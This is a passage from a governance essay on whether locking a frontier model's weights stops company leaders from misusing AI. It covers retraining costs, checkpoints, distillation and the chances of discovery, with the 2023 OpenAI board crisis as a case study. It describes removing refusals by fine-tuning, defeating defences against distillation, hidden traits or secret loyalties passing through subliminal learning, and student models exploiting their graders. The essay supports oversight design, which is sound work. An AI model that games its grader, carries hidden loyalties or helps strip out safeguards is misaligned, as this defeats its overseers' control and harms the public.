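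Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI.

A developer who knows which experiments worked can skip the failures. According to Denain and Wu, companies behind the frontier learn this from publications and rumours, from the behaviour of their rivals' models, or just from knowing that something is possible, so they should be able to use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that prediction and Z.ai's don't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. But the leaders of the company that trained the locked model are better placed than any rival, because they have the settings of the successful run,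 the records of the unsuccessful ones and the finished data.

OpenAI's $5 billion paid for several models and for research towards later ones. Only part of it belongs to any one model, so it doesn't follow that repeating a model costs a tenth of creating it. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computing operations, because chips stand idle less often during them than during experiments.

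DeepSeek's published cost for V3 is a reasonable estimate of what the company's own leaders would have to spend on chip time to train the model again. The figure is $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The figure covers only chip time, so it excludes salaries, and DeepSeek said it also excludes earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The full cost of creating V3 was therefore much higher, but DeepSeek's leaders would not have to repeat that earlier work.

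Training a comparable model again also gets cheaper as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. That is much slower than the improvement in methods, but it lowers the cost even if a leader reuses the company's original training method.

### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

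Leaders can avoid starting from random weights if the custodians have left a useful checkpoint unsecured. The most useful is the base model, the checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining, because only post-training remains.

A checkpoint from shortly before the end of pretraining is almost as good as the final one. Suppose the whole 72-day run in the example was pretraining, and the custodians locked the final checkpoint but overlooked one from day 65. The same 200,000 chips could finish the remaining tenth in a week, and 20,000 chips could finish it in 72 days. The overlooked checkpoint would save the leader as much compute as a tenfold improvement in methods, without having to wait for methods to improve.

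A leader could also start from a sibling model, which the company made from the same base. For example, if the custodians locked Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2, the Fable weights would probably have much the same abilities. If the custodians have locked the entire family, the leader can still start from another company's open-weight model, which the custodians cannot lock.

Post-training a base model can be cheap. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning V3's base model into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, took 147,000 chip-hours. At the same assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's cost. More than two thirds of the hours went into R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone and used to prepare R1.

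R1 came out in January 2025, and later models may need much more post-training. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. If post-training a 2026 frontier model takes months, a leader who has only the base model still has months of work to do, and so has a stronger reason to look for a checkpoint from partway through post-training.

OpenAI has tested how much further training can add to a model that has already been through post-training. Before the company released the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out what the most capable attacker could do with it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on chips, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using OpenAI's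 own training system, they gave a nearly finished version of the model more reinforcement learning, both to remove its refusals and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

Removing the refusals was the easier part. Afterward, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and could still do as well on general benchmarks as before. The researchers also improved its results on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. But overall it remained behind OpenAI's closed model o3 in both biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models did about equally well on a set of outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio.

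OpenAI used these results in deciding to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in finding that the danger was small. The researchers also had not expected general ability to rise dramatically, because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning. A base model has had none, so it can improve more, as R1 shows. The results suggest that a retrained model's capability would depend mainly on the model the leaders started with.

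A lock therefore has to cover every file that the company could use to match the locked model's abilities with relatively little compute. That includes the finished model and its internal variants, the base model, sibling models made from the same base, and checkpoints from post-training and the later part of pretraining. It also includes backups and any copies on cloud providers' machines. Very early checkpoints matter less, because starting from one made a tenth of the way through pretraining saves only a tenth of the compute. Custodians could decide which files to lock by estimating how much compute it would take to turn each one into a comparable model. They would have to revise the estimates as methods improved, since a checkpoint that takes a year to finish today might eventually take only a month or two.

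### Failed runs, know-how and lost data

A second run might fail. Chips break down, training can become unstable, and a change that helped a small model may harm a large one. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that work at small scale but not at large. If each attempt at the 72-day run had an even chance of failing at the very end, the leader would need two attempts on average, or almost five months. This is pessimistic because engineers can usually go back to a recent checkpoint instead of starting again. DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll back to a checkpoint while training V3.

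A leader who repeats the old run exactly, with the same settings, data and type of chip, has the lowest risk of failure but needs as much compute as before. Using a tenth of that compute requires newer methods, which the company may never have tried together in a run of that size. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, considers experiments essential before a long and costly pretraining run. A leader with few chips would also need compute for these experiments, unless the company was already running them for its next official model.

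A lack of know-how is a more serious obstacle for outsiders than for a company's own leaders. Engineers learn much that they never write down, such as which warning signs they can ignore and which mean that a training run is about to fail. A thief who stole the code and data would not get this knowledge. The company's leaders can assign the engineers who have it to another run, so they would face this obstacle only if those engineers left or refused to help.

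Some data would also be hard to gather again, because websites close or block automated collection, licences expire, and newer web pages contain more text written by AI. But the company can reuse the copy it stored for the first run. Reusing data after its licence has expired might be unlawful, though that would be unlikely to stop someone planning to seize power.

Losing part of the data may not matter much either. Before pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several other biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cuts for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, but the two models did about equally well on biology tests after Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both. This is only one comparison in one field, and losing a whole collection of practice tasks could do more damage. But a company planning its next model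 has good reason to keep its data, so lost data will rarely stop its leaders from training a comparable model.

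## Distillation from a locked model

Unlike retraining, distillation requires the locked model, which it uses as a teacher. Premise 3 is that anyone allowed to use the locked model can distill a comparable model from it. Weight custody does little to prevent this, because it doesn't restrict everyday use of the model.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier companies regularly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, so the leadership would already have the software and the staff. The quality of the student depends partly on whether the teacher supplies probabilities, generated text or grades.

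### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A network that reads handwritten digits computes a score for each of the ten digits and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce a large network's probabilities as well as the correct answers. They used this formula:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

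Here zᵢ is the score for digit i, qᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the digits. T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose an image of a 2 scores 10 for "2", 5 for "3" and 0 for "7", and ignore the other digits. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3 per cent, 0.7 per cent and 0.005 per cent. At a temperature of 5, they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The higher temperature gives the less likely digits enough probability for the student to learn from them. Their probabilities contain information that the correct answer lacks, in this case that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

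During training, the teacher and the student process the same image at the same high temperature, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Afterward, the student runs at a temperature of 1. The large teacher network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

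Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used to train a student. After they adjusted the one number that set how readily the student answered "3", it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment that gave the best test result, which inflates the figure. Even so, the student had learned most of what it needed to recognise 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. If language models behave similarly, a teacher's probabilities may still reveal something about a dangerous topic after custodians remove that topic from its answers.

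Each time a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every one of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities is simplest if the two share a vocabulary, as models from one company often do. It also requires access to those probabilities, and outside customers usually get few or none of them.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple measured how well distillation works for language models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already existed, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, up to an amount of compute that rose with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training caught up. If the researchers also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student, ordinary training was generally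 the better use of compute. A company with a locked frontier model has already trained the teacher, so its leaders are in the more favourable position. But when the teacher was too far ahead of the student, a better teacher sometimes produced a worse student.

### Training on written answers and reasoning

The simplest method needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, as in pretraining. If the teacher reasons before it answers, the reasoning is often the most useful text, because it contains intermediate steps that the final answer leaves out.

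DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known early example. Towards the end of R1's main round of reinforcement learning, the company had the model answer many questions and kept about 800,000 samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, describes them as roughly three quarters reasoning problems and one quarter general queries. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek used these samples to fine-tune smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

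DeepSeek also tested whether one of those models could have learned as much without a teacher. It trained the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this model scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the distilled model scored 72.6 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they scored 40.2 and 57.2 per cent respectively. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME and 65.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

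The student therefore came fairly close to a teacher with about twenty times as many parameters. A single round of fine-tuning was enough because R1's training had already done the compute-intensive work of finding good ways to solve the problems by trial and error. A leader who used a locked model as a teacher would avoid the same work. These results are from January 2025, though, and are for short problems with answers that a program can check.

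### Grading the student's own attempts

The teacher can also grade the student's own work. The student makes several attempts at a task, the teacher scores each one against a set of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. This is most useful for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as strategic advice and persuasive writing, two of the uses that Forethought worries about.

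Each grade requires very little text from the teacher, but training the student takes many grades. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek graded them with simple automatic rules instead of a teacher. If a locked model had to grade that many attempts, a limit on its text output might not stop the training, but a limit on the number of requests would.

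A student can also learn to exploit its grader by writing answers that score well without being good. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for not using a model to grade reasoning tasks. DeepSeek did use a model's scores for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use encouraged the student to exploit them. A locked model's grades might therefore be more useful late in a student's training than for teaching it most of what it knows.

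Alibaba combined grading with probabilities in its Qwen3 models. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point, and the training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets a correction for every token instead of one grade for the whole answer, and the corrections apply to mistakes it actually makes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's written answers. That model scored 55.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME. It reached 67.6 per cent after 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4 per cent after 1,800 chip-hours of token-by-token correction.

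### What the leadership could get from the teacher

An outside customer of a closed model gets its final answers, after the company's filters have checked them, and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. The company limits how much each customer can use the model and can close an account for suspicious activity. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the distiller can get and how much compute is available for training.

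The leadership is better placed on both counts. It may be able to obtain the model's full reasoning and probabilities without usage limits, and the staff who look for unauthorised distillation work for it. It may not need to query the locked model at all if the company has stored enough of the model's reasoning from earlier work. Custodians could reduce these advantages through the standing arrangement that sets which interface people may use, but they would also need custody of outputs the company has already saved.

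OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which the company tested how much access to a teacher model's full reasoning helps a student model. The teacher did coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and two students that started from the same pretrained model learned from its work. One student learned from what a user can normally see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of software tools. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning.

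The teacher was about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's account of the study, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), which also reports the scores. ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs used in web browsers. SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test.

| Test | Stage of training | Reasoning allowed | Score after learning from summaries | Score after learning from exact reasoning |
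|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

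Exact reasoning helped students most when they could reason at great length. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after reinforcement learning, the student that had learned from exact reasoning stayed ahead only at the largest reasoning budget tested. With smaller budgets, the student that had learned from summaries did better. A leader with thousands of chips could run long reasoning and would benefit from full access to the teacher, but one who had to hide the work on a few chips might do better with the summaries.

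Reinforcement learning also made up for much of what the summaries left out. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, and the advantage of training on the exact reasoning shrank from about 12 points to 8. The leaders of a frontier company have the practice tasks and engineers for this training, so hiding the teacher's reasoning from them would weaken the student but wouldn't stop them from training one.

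OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. But it has a commercial reason to protect that reasoning, and it tested only one starting model. The comparison shows what a student gains from the teacher's exact reasoning beyond ordinary access, not how close either student came to the teacher.

### What a distillation run costs

The rule used earlier for training compute also applies to fine-tuning. Suppose that a student with 32 billion parameters learns from 800,000 samples of 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens in all. The training compute is

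6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is some three millionths of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the fine-tuning takes about 1,070 chip-hours, and a hundred chips could finish it overnight.

This figure excludes the student's pretraining. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for a model of this size takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. A leader can skip this step by downloading an open-weight model, unless they need a better student than any available for download.

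The figure also excludes the computation needed to run the teacher. Writing a token takes about two operations for each weight the teacher uses, so a teacher like R1, which uses 37 billion weights per token, needs about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write the 8 billion tokens. Chips work much less efficiently when they generate text. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the teacher's answers would take about 1,600 chip-hours, or four times that if the developer kept only one answer in four. A teacher that used ten times as many weights per token would need ten times as many chip-hours. Running the teacher could therefore take much more chip time than training the student, and under weight custody it would happen on machines the custodians can monitor.

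A 32-billion-parameter student would be far too weak to replace most frontier models of late 2026. Training a larger student, which uses 200 billion weights for each token, on a trillion tokens (100 million answers of 10,000 tokens each) would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 17 days on 2,000 chips. That is about 0.25% of the compute used in the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, so a compute limit designed for pretraining might not apply to it. The reinforcement learning that OpenAI's students needed would take additional compute.

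### Distillation by competitors

Competitors have tried to distill closed models on a large scale, with much worse access than a company's own leaders would have. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

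Later reports describe even larger campaigns. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a September report by Anthropic, which found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. In July, OpenAI disrupted a campaign to copy its models' capabilities that involved a cluster of more than 15,000 users. It linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Both attributions come from American companies that compete with the firms they accuse.

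People disagree about how much the data helped. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook on post-training cited above, doubted in his newsletter that distillation explains as much of the Chinese companies' progress as Anthropic suggested in its announcement. He thought DeepSeek's share was too small to have mattered much. Rough arithmetic supports him about DeepSeek. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek collected 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, less than a fifth of what it used to distill R1. On the same assumption, MiniMax collected 130 billion, which is harder to dismiss as too little to matter.

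The American think tank CNAS (2026) treats distillation as more important. It lists adversarial distillation, meaning distillation without permission from the teacher model's owner, alongside industrial espionage and efforts to obtain more computing power. CNAS also points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often. That would suit a leader who wanted a model for one purpose and did not need it to match the locked model at everything else.

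Researchers put the gap between Chinese and American models at three to six months. Saif Khan, an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times, estimates that it could almost double without distillation. The same article describes much of China's progress as homegrown. If Khan is right, access through fraudulent accounts saves several months of development for companies that can already train good models. A frontier company's own leaders would probably gain more, since they would have better access to the teacher model and more compute to train the student.

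In autumn 2026, both American companies announced stronger defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic also said that Z.ai had tried to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3. If the attempt succeeded, a leader who downloaded GLM-5.3 in place of a locked Claude model would get some of Claude's abilities.

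OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, checks requests and responses with separate classifiers, and looks for coordinated groups of accounts. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Because the model also changed, the drop can't be attributed to the newer safeguards alone.

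*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), an independent study, found less encouraging results for defences that change or restrict a model's output. Their effectiveness depended heavily on the task, and one that interfered with the student model's learning in another area had no effect on its ability to write code. Jiang considers current defences of this kind insufficient to prevent copying in general.

Even perfect defences of this sort would not stop the company's leaders, because they decide which accounts the defences apply to. They could exempt an internal project, give it a legitimate-sounding purpose, or have staff retrieve the full reasoning from the company's records. The defences would bind the leaders only if someone outside the leadership controlled the exemptions.

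### Which skills and safeguards carry over

The distiller chooses the examples the student learns from, so the student can acquire the teacher's skills without its safeguards. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harmful answers in its last stage of reinforcement learning, using a grader trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. But DeepSeek had generated the 800,000 samples for distillation before that stage, so they could not have passed on what R1 learned in it. The distilled models had no such stage of their own.

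Anthropic considers models built through illicit distillation unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum also warns about capabilities spreading without them. Both speak for companies that want to stop distillation, but the claim is plausible because the mechanism is simple. Competitors may add their own safeguards before releasing a model, but a leader who wants a model without guardrails would leave them out.

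A locked teacher that refuses to attack computer networks will not provide examples of how to do it. OpenAI's experiment suggests that such refusals are a weak obstacle in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. The teacher's examples came from ordinary coding and defensive work, yet in tests the students exploited software flaws. Refusals might be a better obstacle where a task depends on particular hazardous facts, which a student is less likely to pick up from harmless examples.

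Factual knowledge may be harder to copy into a small student than reasoning is. VibeThinker-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina, performed about as well in mathematics and programming as models at least 200 times larger, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. It solved 123 of 128 problems at the first attempt in programming contests held after its training ended. But it fell well behind larger models on a science test that requires broad knowledge. Sina improved the model mainly through its own post-training, not with a larger teacher, so the result shows what a small model can learn, whatever the training method. A small student might be enough for a leader who wanted help with programming, but broad political or scientific advice would require a much larger one.

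### Hidden traits

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's dispositions from examples that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterward.

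The effect extended to harmful behavior as well as harmless preferences. In another experiment, the researchers used a teacher whose earlier training had made it give harmful advice. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to about a tenth of a set of neutral questions, whereas the original model almost never did.

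The trait passed on reliably only when the teacher and the student shared a base model or had very closely matched ones. For example, numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano did not affect a student based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same weights and one changes slightly, a small step of training the other on any of the changed model's outputs moves it toward the changed model, or at least not away from it. The outputs contain patterns that influence only a model with nearly the same weights. A person or a different model checking them may find nothing wrong.

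Secret loyalties could spread this way. Suppose a locked model has a hidden loyalty to a former executive, and the new leadership distills it into a sibling model made from the same base. The student might acquire that loyalty even if staff inspect every example. This kind of transfer is much less likely if the student is another company's open-weight model, although examples that express the loyalty openly could still teach it. A secretly loyal model outside custody could also influence an official model that learns from its outputs, if the two have the same base.

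A shared base might also pass on traits that the leader doesn't want, such as a reluctance to help with a coup. Whether that reluctance would survive the student's later training is uncertain, because the experiments dealt with preferences and harmful tendencies rather than refusals. The leader could avoid this risk by choosing an unrelated base, but might then have to start with a weaker student.

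### Where a student may fall short

How much distillation can achieve depends largely on the student's base model. If the custodians have locked the company's base models and related models, the best remaining student is probably an open-weight model, which in 2026 would start several months behind the frontier. Training it on the locked model's outputs could narrow the gap, particularly in skills the leader selects. But the Apple experiments suggest that the student may lack the knowledge or capacity to make use of a much stronger teacher. A leader who wants a better base model has to retrain one, and pretraining costs much more than distillation.

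Close imitation on short problems also doesn't guarantee success on long ones. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A teacher that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes the task in 61 per cent of attempts. A student that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it in less than 1 per cent of attempts, although the two would look almost the same in a test of single steps. Real systems can notice and correct some mistakes, which narrows the gap. But the student may also be worse at noticing and correcting them if it learned from the teacher's successful attempts and saw few examples of recovery from an error.

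Token-by-token corrections like Alibaba's address this weakness, as does further reinforcement learning. But for tasks that take an AI system hours or days, both methods require many long attempts, which use much more compute than fine-tuning on finished answers. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by more on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, which fits this pattern. Distillation may not be the cause, since AISI compared finished models, not training methods.

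Tasks that nobody has attempted are harder still, because the distiller cannot collect examples of them from the teacher. DeepSeek concluded from its comparison that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the existing limits of AI may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A student might therefore do well at the programming and planning that the locked model has demonstrated, but fail when a government or a rival company responds in a way its examples didn't cover.

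## Time, people and the chance of being noticed

Premise 4 is that a company's leaders can train or distill a comparable model before others notice and stop them. Retraining takes months even with a large part of the company's chips, while a distillation run may take only weeks. How many people learn of the work in that time, and what they can do about it, depends on whether the leaders order it openly, disguise its purpose or hide it.

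### Three kinds of leader

A chief executive who acts openly can order a new model, because approving training runs is part of the job. The engineers know what they are building, the cloud providers supply computing power under existing contracts, and the board hears about the project in the usual way. Since nothing is hidden, the only check is that the engineers might refuse to do the work or the directors might refuse to let it continue. For example, a chief executive might announce that the company will train a second guardrail-free model for a defence ministry while custodians hold the first. If the custodians' authority covers only the locked files, they can object but can't stop the project. The chief executive could also ask the board to replace the custodians, which would be quicker than training a new model.

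A leader who gives a false business reason may have little trouble being believed, because models without guardrails have legitimate uses. OpenAI, for example, removed the refusals from gpt-oss to find out how dangerous the model could become. If a leader ordered similar work as safety testing and kept the result for private use, the engineers might do everything properly and never learn the real purpose. Suppliers would see an ordinary order, and the board might see one line in a research budget. The project would leave plenty of records, but they would contain the false reason, so someone would have to compare the stated purpose with what the leader did with the model to expose the lie.

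A leader who works in secret needs fewer people but has to trust each of them much more. A small group must have the skills to train the model, colleagues who manage the chips and the accounts must either fail to notice the project or keep quiet about it, and the directors must not ask about it. Suppliers are a smaller obstacle, since a cloud provider may know how much computing power the company uses without knowing what it is for. A secret project can't use so many chips that official work suffers, so it will usually take longer than an open one.

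### Delay as the value of a lock

The best argument for locking weights is that it delays a leader and makes secrecy harder. A chief executive with access to a guardrail-free checkpoint could start using it the same evening, perhaps without anyone else's help. If custodians hold every useful checkpoint, the chief executive must first organise a project to produce one. That takes time and chips, and it leaves traces such as computing logs, invoices, code and messages between colleagues, any of which could lead someone to ask what is going on.

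A simple formula shows how much the delay could matter. If p is the chance that someone discovers the project in any one month, the chance that nobody discovers it in that month is 1 − p. The chance that it stays hidden for T months in a row is (1 − p)^T, so the chance of discovery is

1 − (1 − p)^T

The monthly chances in the table below are invented, because nobody has measured how often people discover such projects. Seventeen days is the length of the larger distillation run calculated earlier, and two years is roughly how long retraining took in the example with 20,000 chips.

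| Length of the project | Chance of discovery at 5% a month | Chance of discovery at 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| One week | about 1% | about 5% |
| 17 days | about 3% | about 12% |
| Three months | about 14% | about 49% |
| Two years | about 71% | over 99% |

If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent a month, a lock on the weights that lengthens the work from a week to three months raises the total chance of discovery from about 5 to about 49 per cent. The increase is much smaller if the leader can distill a good enough model in 17 days, because the delay lasts only as long as the fastest route to a usable model.

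The formula also shows why a leader acting in secret can't solve the problem just by using fewer chips. In the earlier example, a run on 200,000 chips took 72 days, and a 20 per cent monthly chance of discovery gave a 41 per cent chance over the whole run. With a tenth of the chips, the run takes ten times as long, so the monthly chance has to fall to about 2 per cent to keep the overall risk at 41 per cent. A smaller project is harder to notice, but its monthly chance of discovery may not fall that far.

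In real projects, the risk of being noticed varies from month to month. It may be highest at the beginning, when the leader has to recruit people and move chips away from other work, and at the end, when someone starts using the model. A leader who gives a false business reason for the project may face little risk during training, because the project is visible to everybody but doesn't look suspicious.

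Discovery must also come early enough for someone to act. Suppose a board needs a month to investigate and intervene. It can then stop a three-month project only if the discovery comes in the first two months. The chance of that is 36 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for discovery at any point in the project. If the board then stops the leader only half the time, the lock gives an 18 per cent chance of preventing the misuse, which is much better than nothing but much lower than the chance of discovery.

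A lock also makes innocent explanations harder to believe, an advantage the formula leaves out. A chief executive who copies an unguarded file can claim to have needed it for a test. Secretly rebuilding a model the company already owns is harder to explain. But this advantage disappears if the leader can present the replacement as the company's next official model, since frontier companies are always working on one.

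### OpenAI in November 2023

No AI company's chief executive is known to have secretly trained a model. The closest example of a board confronting its chief executive is the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, which was not about secret training.

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company and had the legal power to dismiss him. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

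By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reversed Altman's dismissal and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had helped dismiss Altman, also signed it and apologised publicly. Investors were looking for legal ways to force the board to give in.

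Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer and its supplier of computing power, had made the threat practical by promising on Sunday to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal, and that it estimated that bringing over Altman and his team would cost nearly $25 billion. Courthouse News adds that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining a competitor.

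Nadella also reassured customers that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he told On With Kara Swisher (2023), a New York Magazine podcast, and added that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work.

Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Toner said Microsoft's job offers made the staff's threat to leave more credible and gave Altman much more leverage. Nadella acknowledged in the same trial that he had rejected some candidates for the new board and approved others. According to GeekWire,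 he said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board had been free to ignore it.

If OpenAI's directors had also been the custodians of its weights, they could have refused to let Altman take the models with him. But if the staff had carried out their threat to quit, the board would have been left with the files and 23 employees, and nearly everyone who knew how to make the next model would have been at a company with chips, data and money. Most of the custodians would also have been replaced within a week, when they lost their board seats. Directors are therefore weak custodians if a chief executive's supporters can force them out.

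The episode is less clear evidence that compute, data and staff can replace a model. Microsoft had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so it was not locked out as a leader would be by custodians. Nadella was also trying to calm customers when he said Microsoft had everything, and his claim was never tested because the staff never left. In his 2026 testimony, he described the earlier decision to invest as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for its partner.

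The crisis also shows that discovery by itself can achieve little. RTÉ reports that Sutskever testified that he spent about a year gathering evidence to show directors what he considered a pattern of lying by Altman. The directors had this evidence and used their legal power to dismiss him, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. People disagreed about what the evidence meant. A law firm's investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

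### Whether staff would object

OpenAI's employees proved to be a very strong check on the board's authority because the company was worth little without them. A chief executive who wanted to misuse a model would depend on much the same people. They could stop the project by refusing to work on it, but it is unclear whether they would want to.

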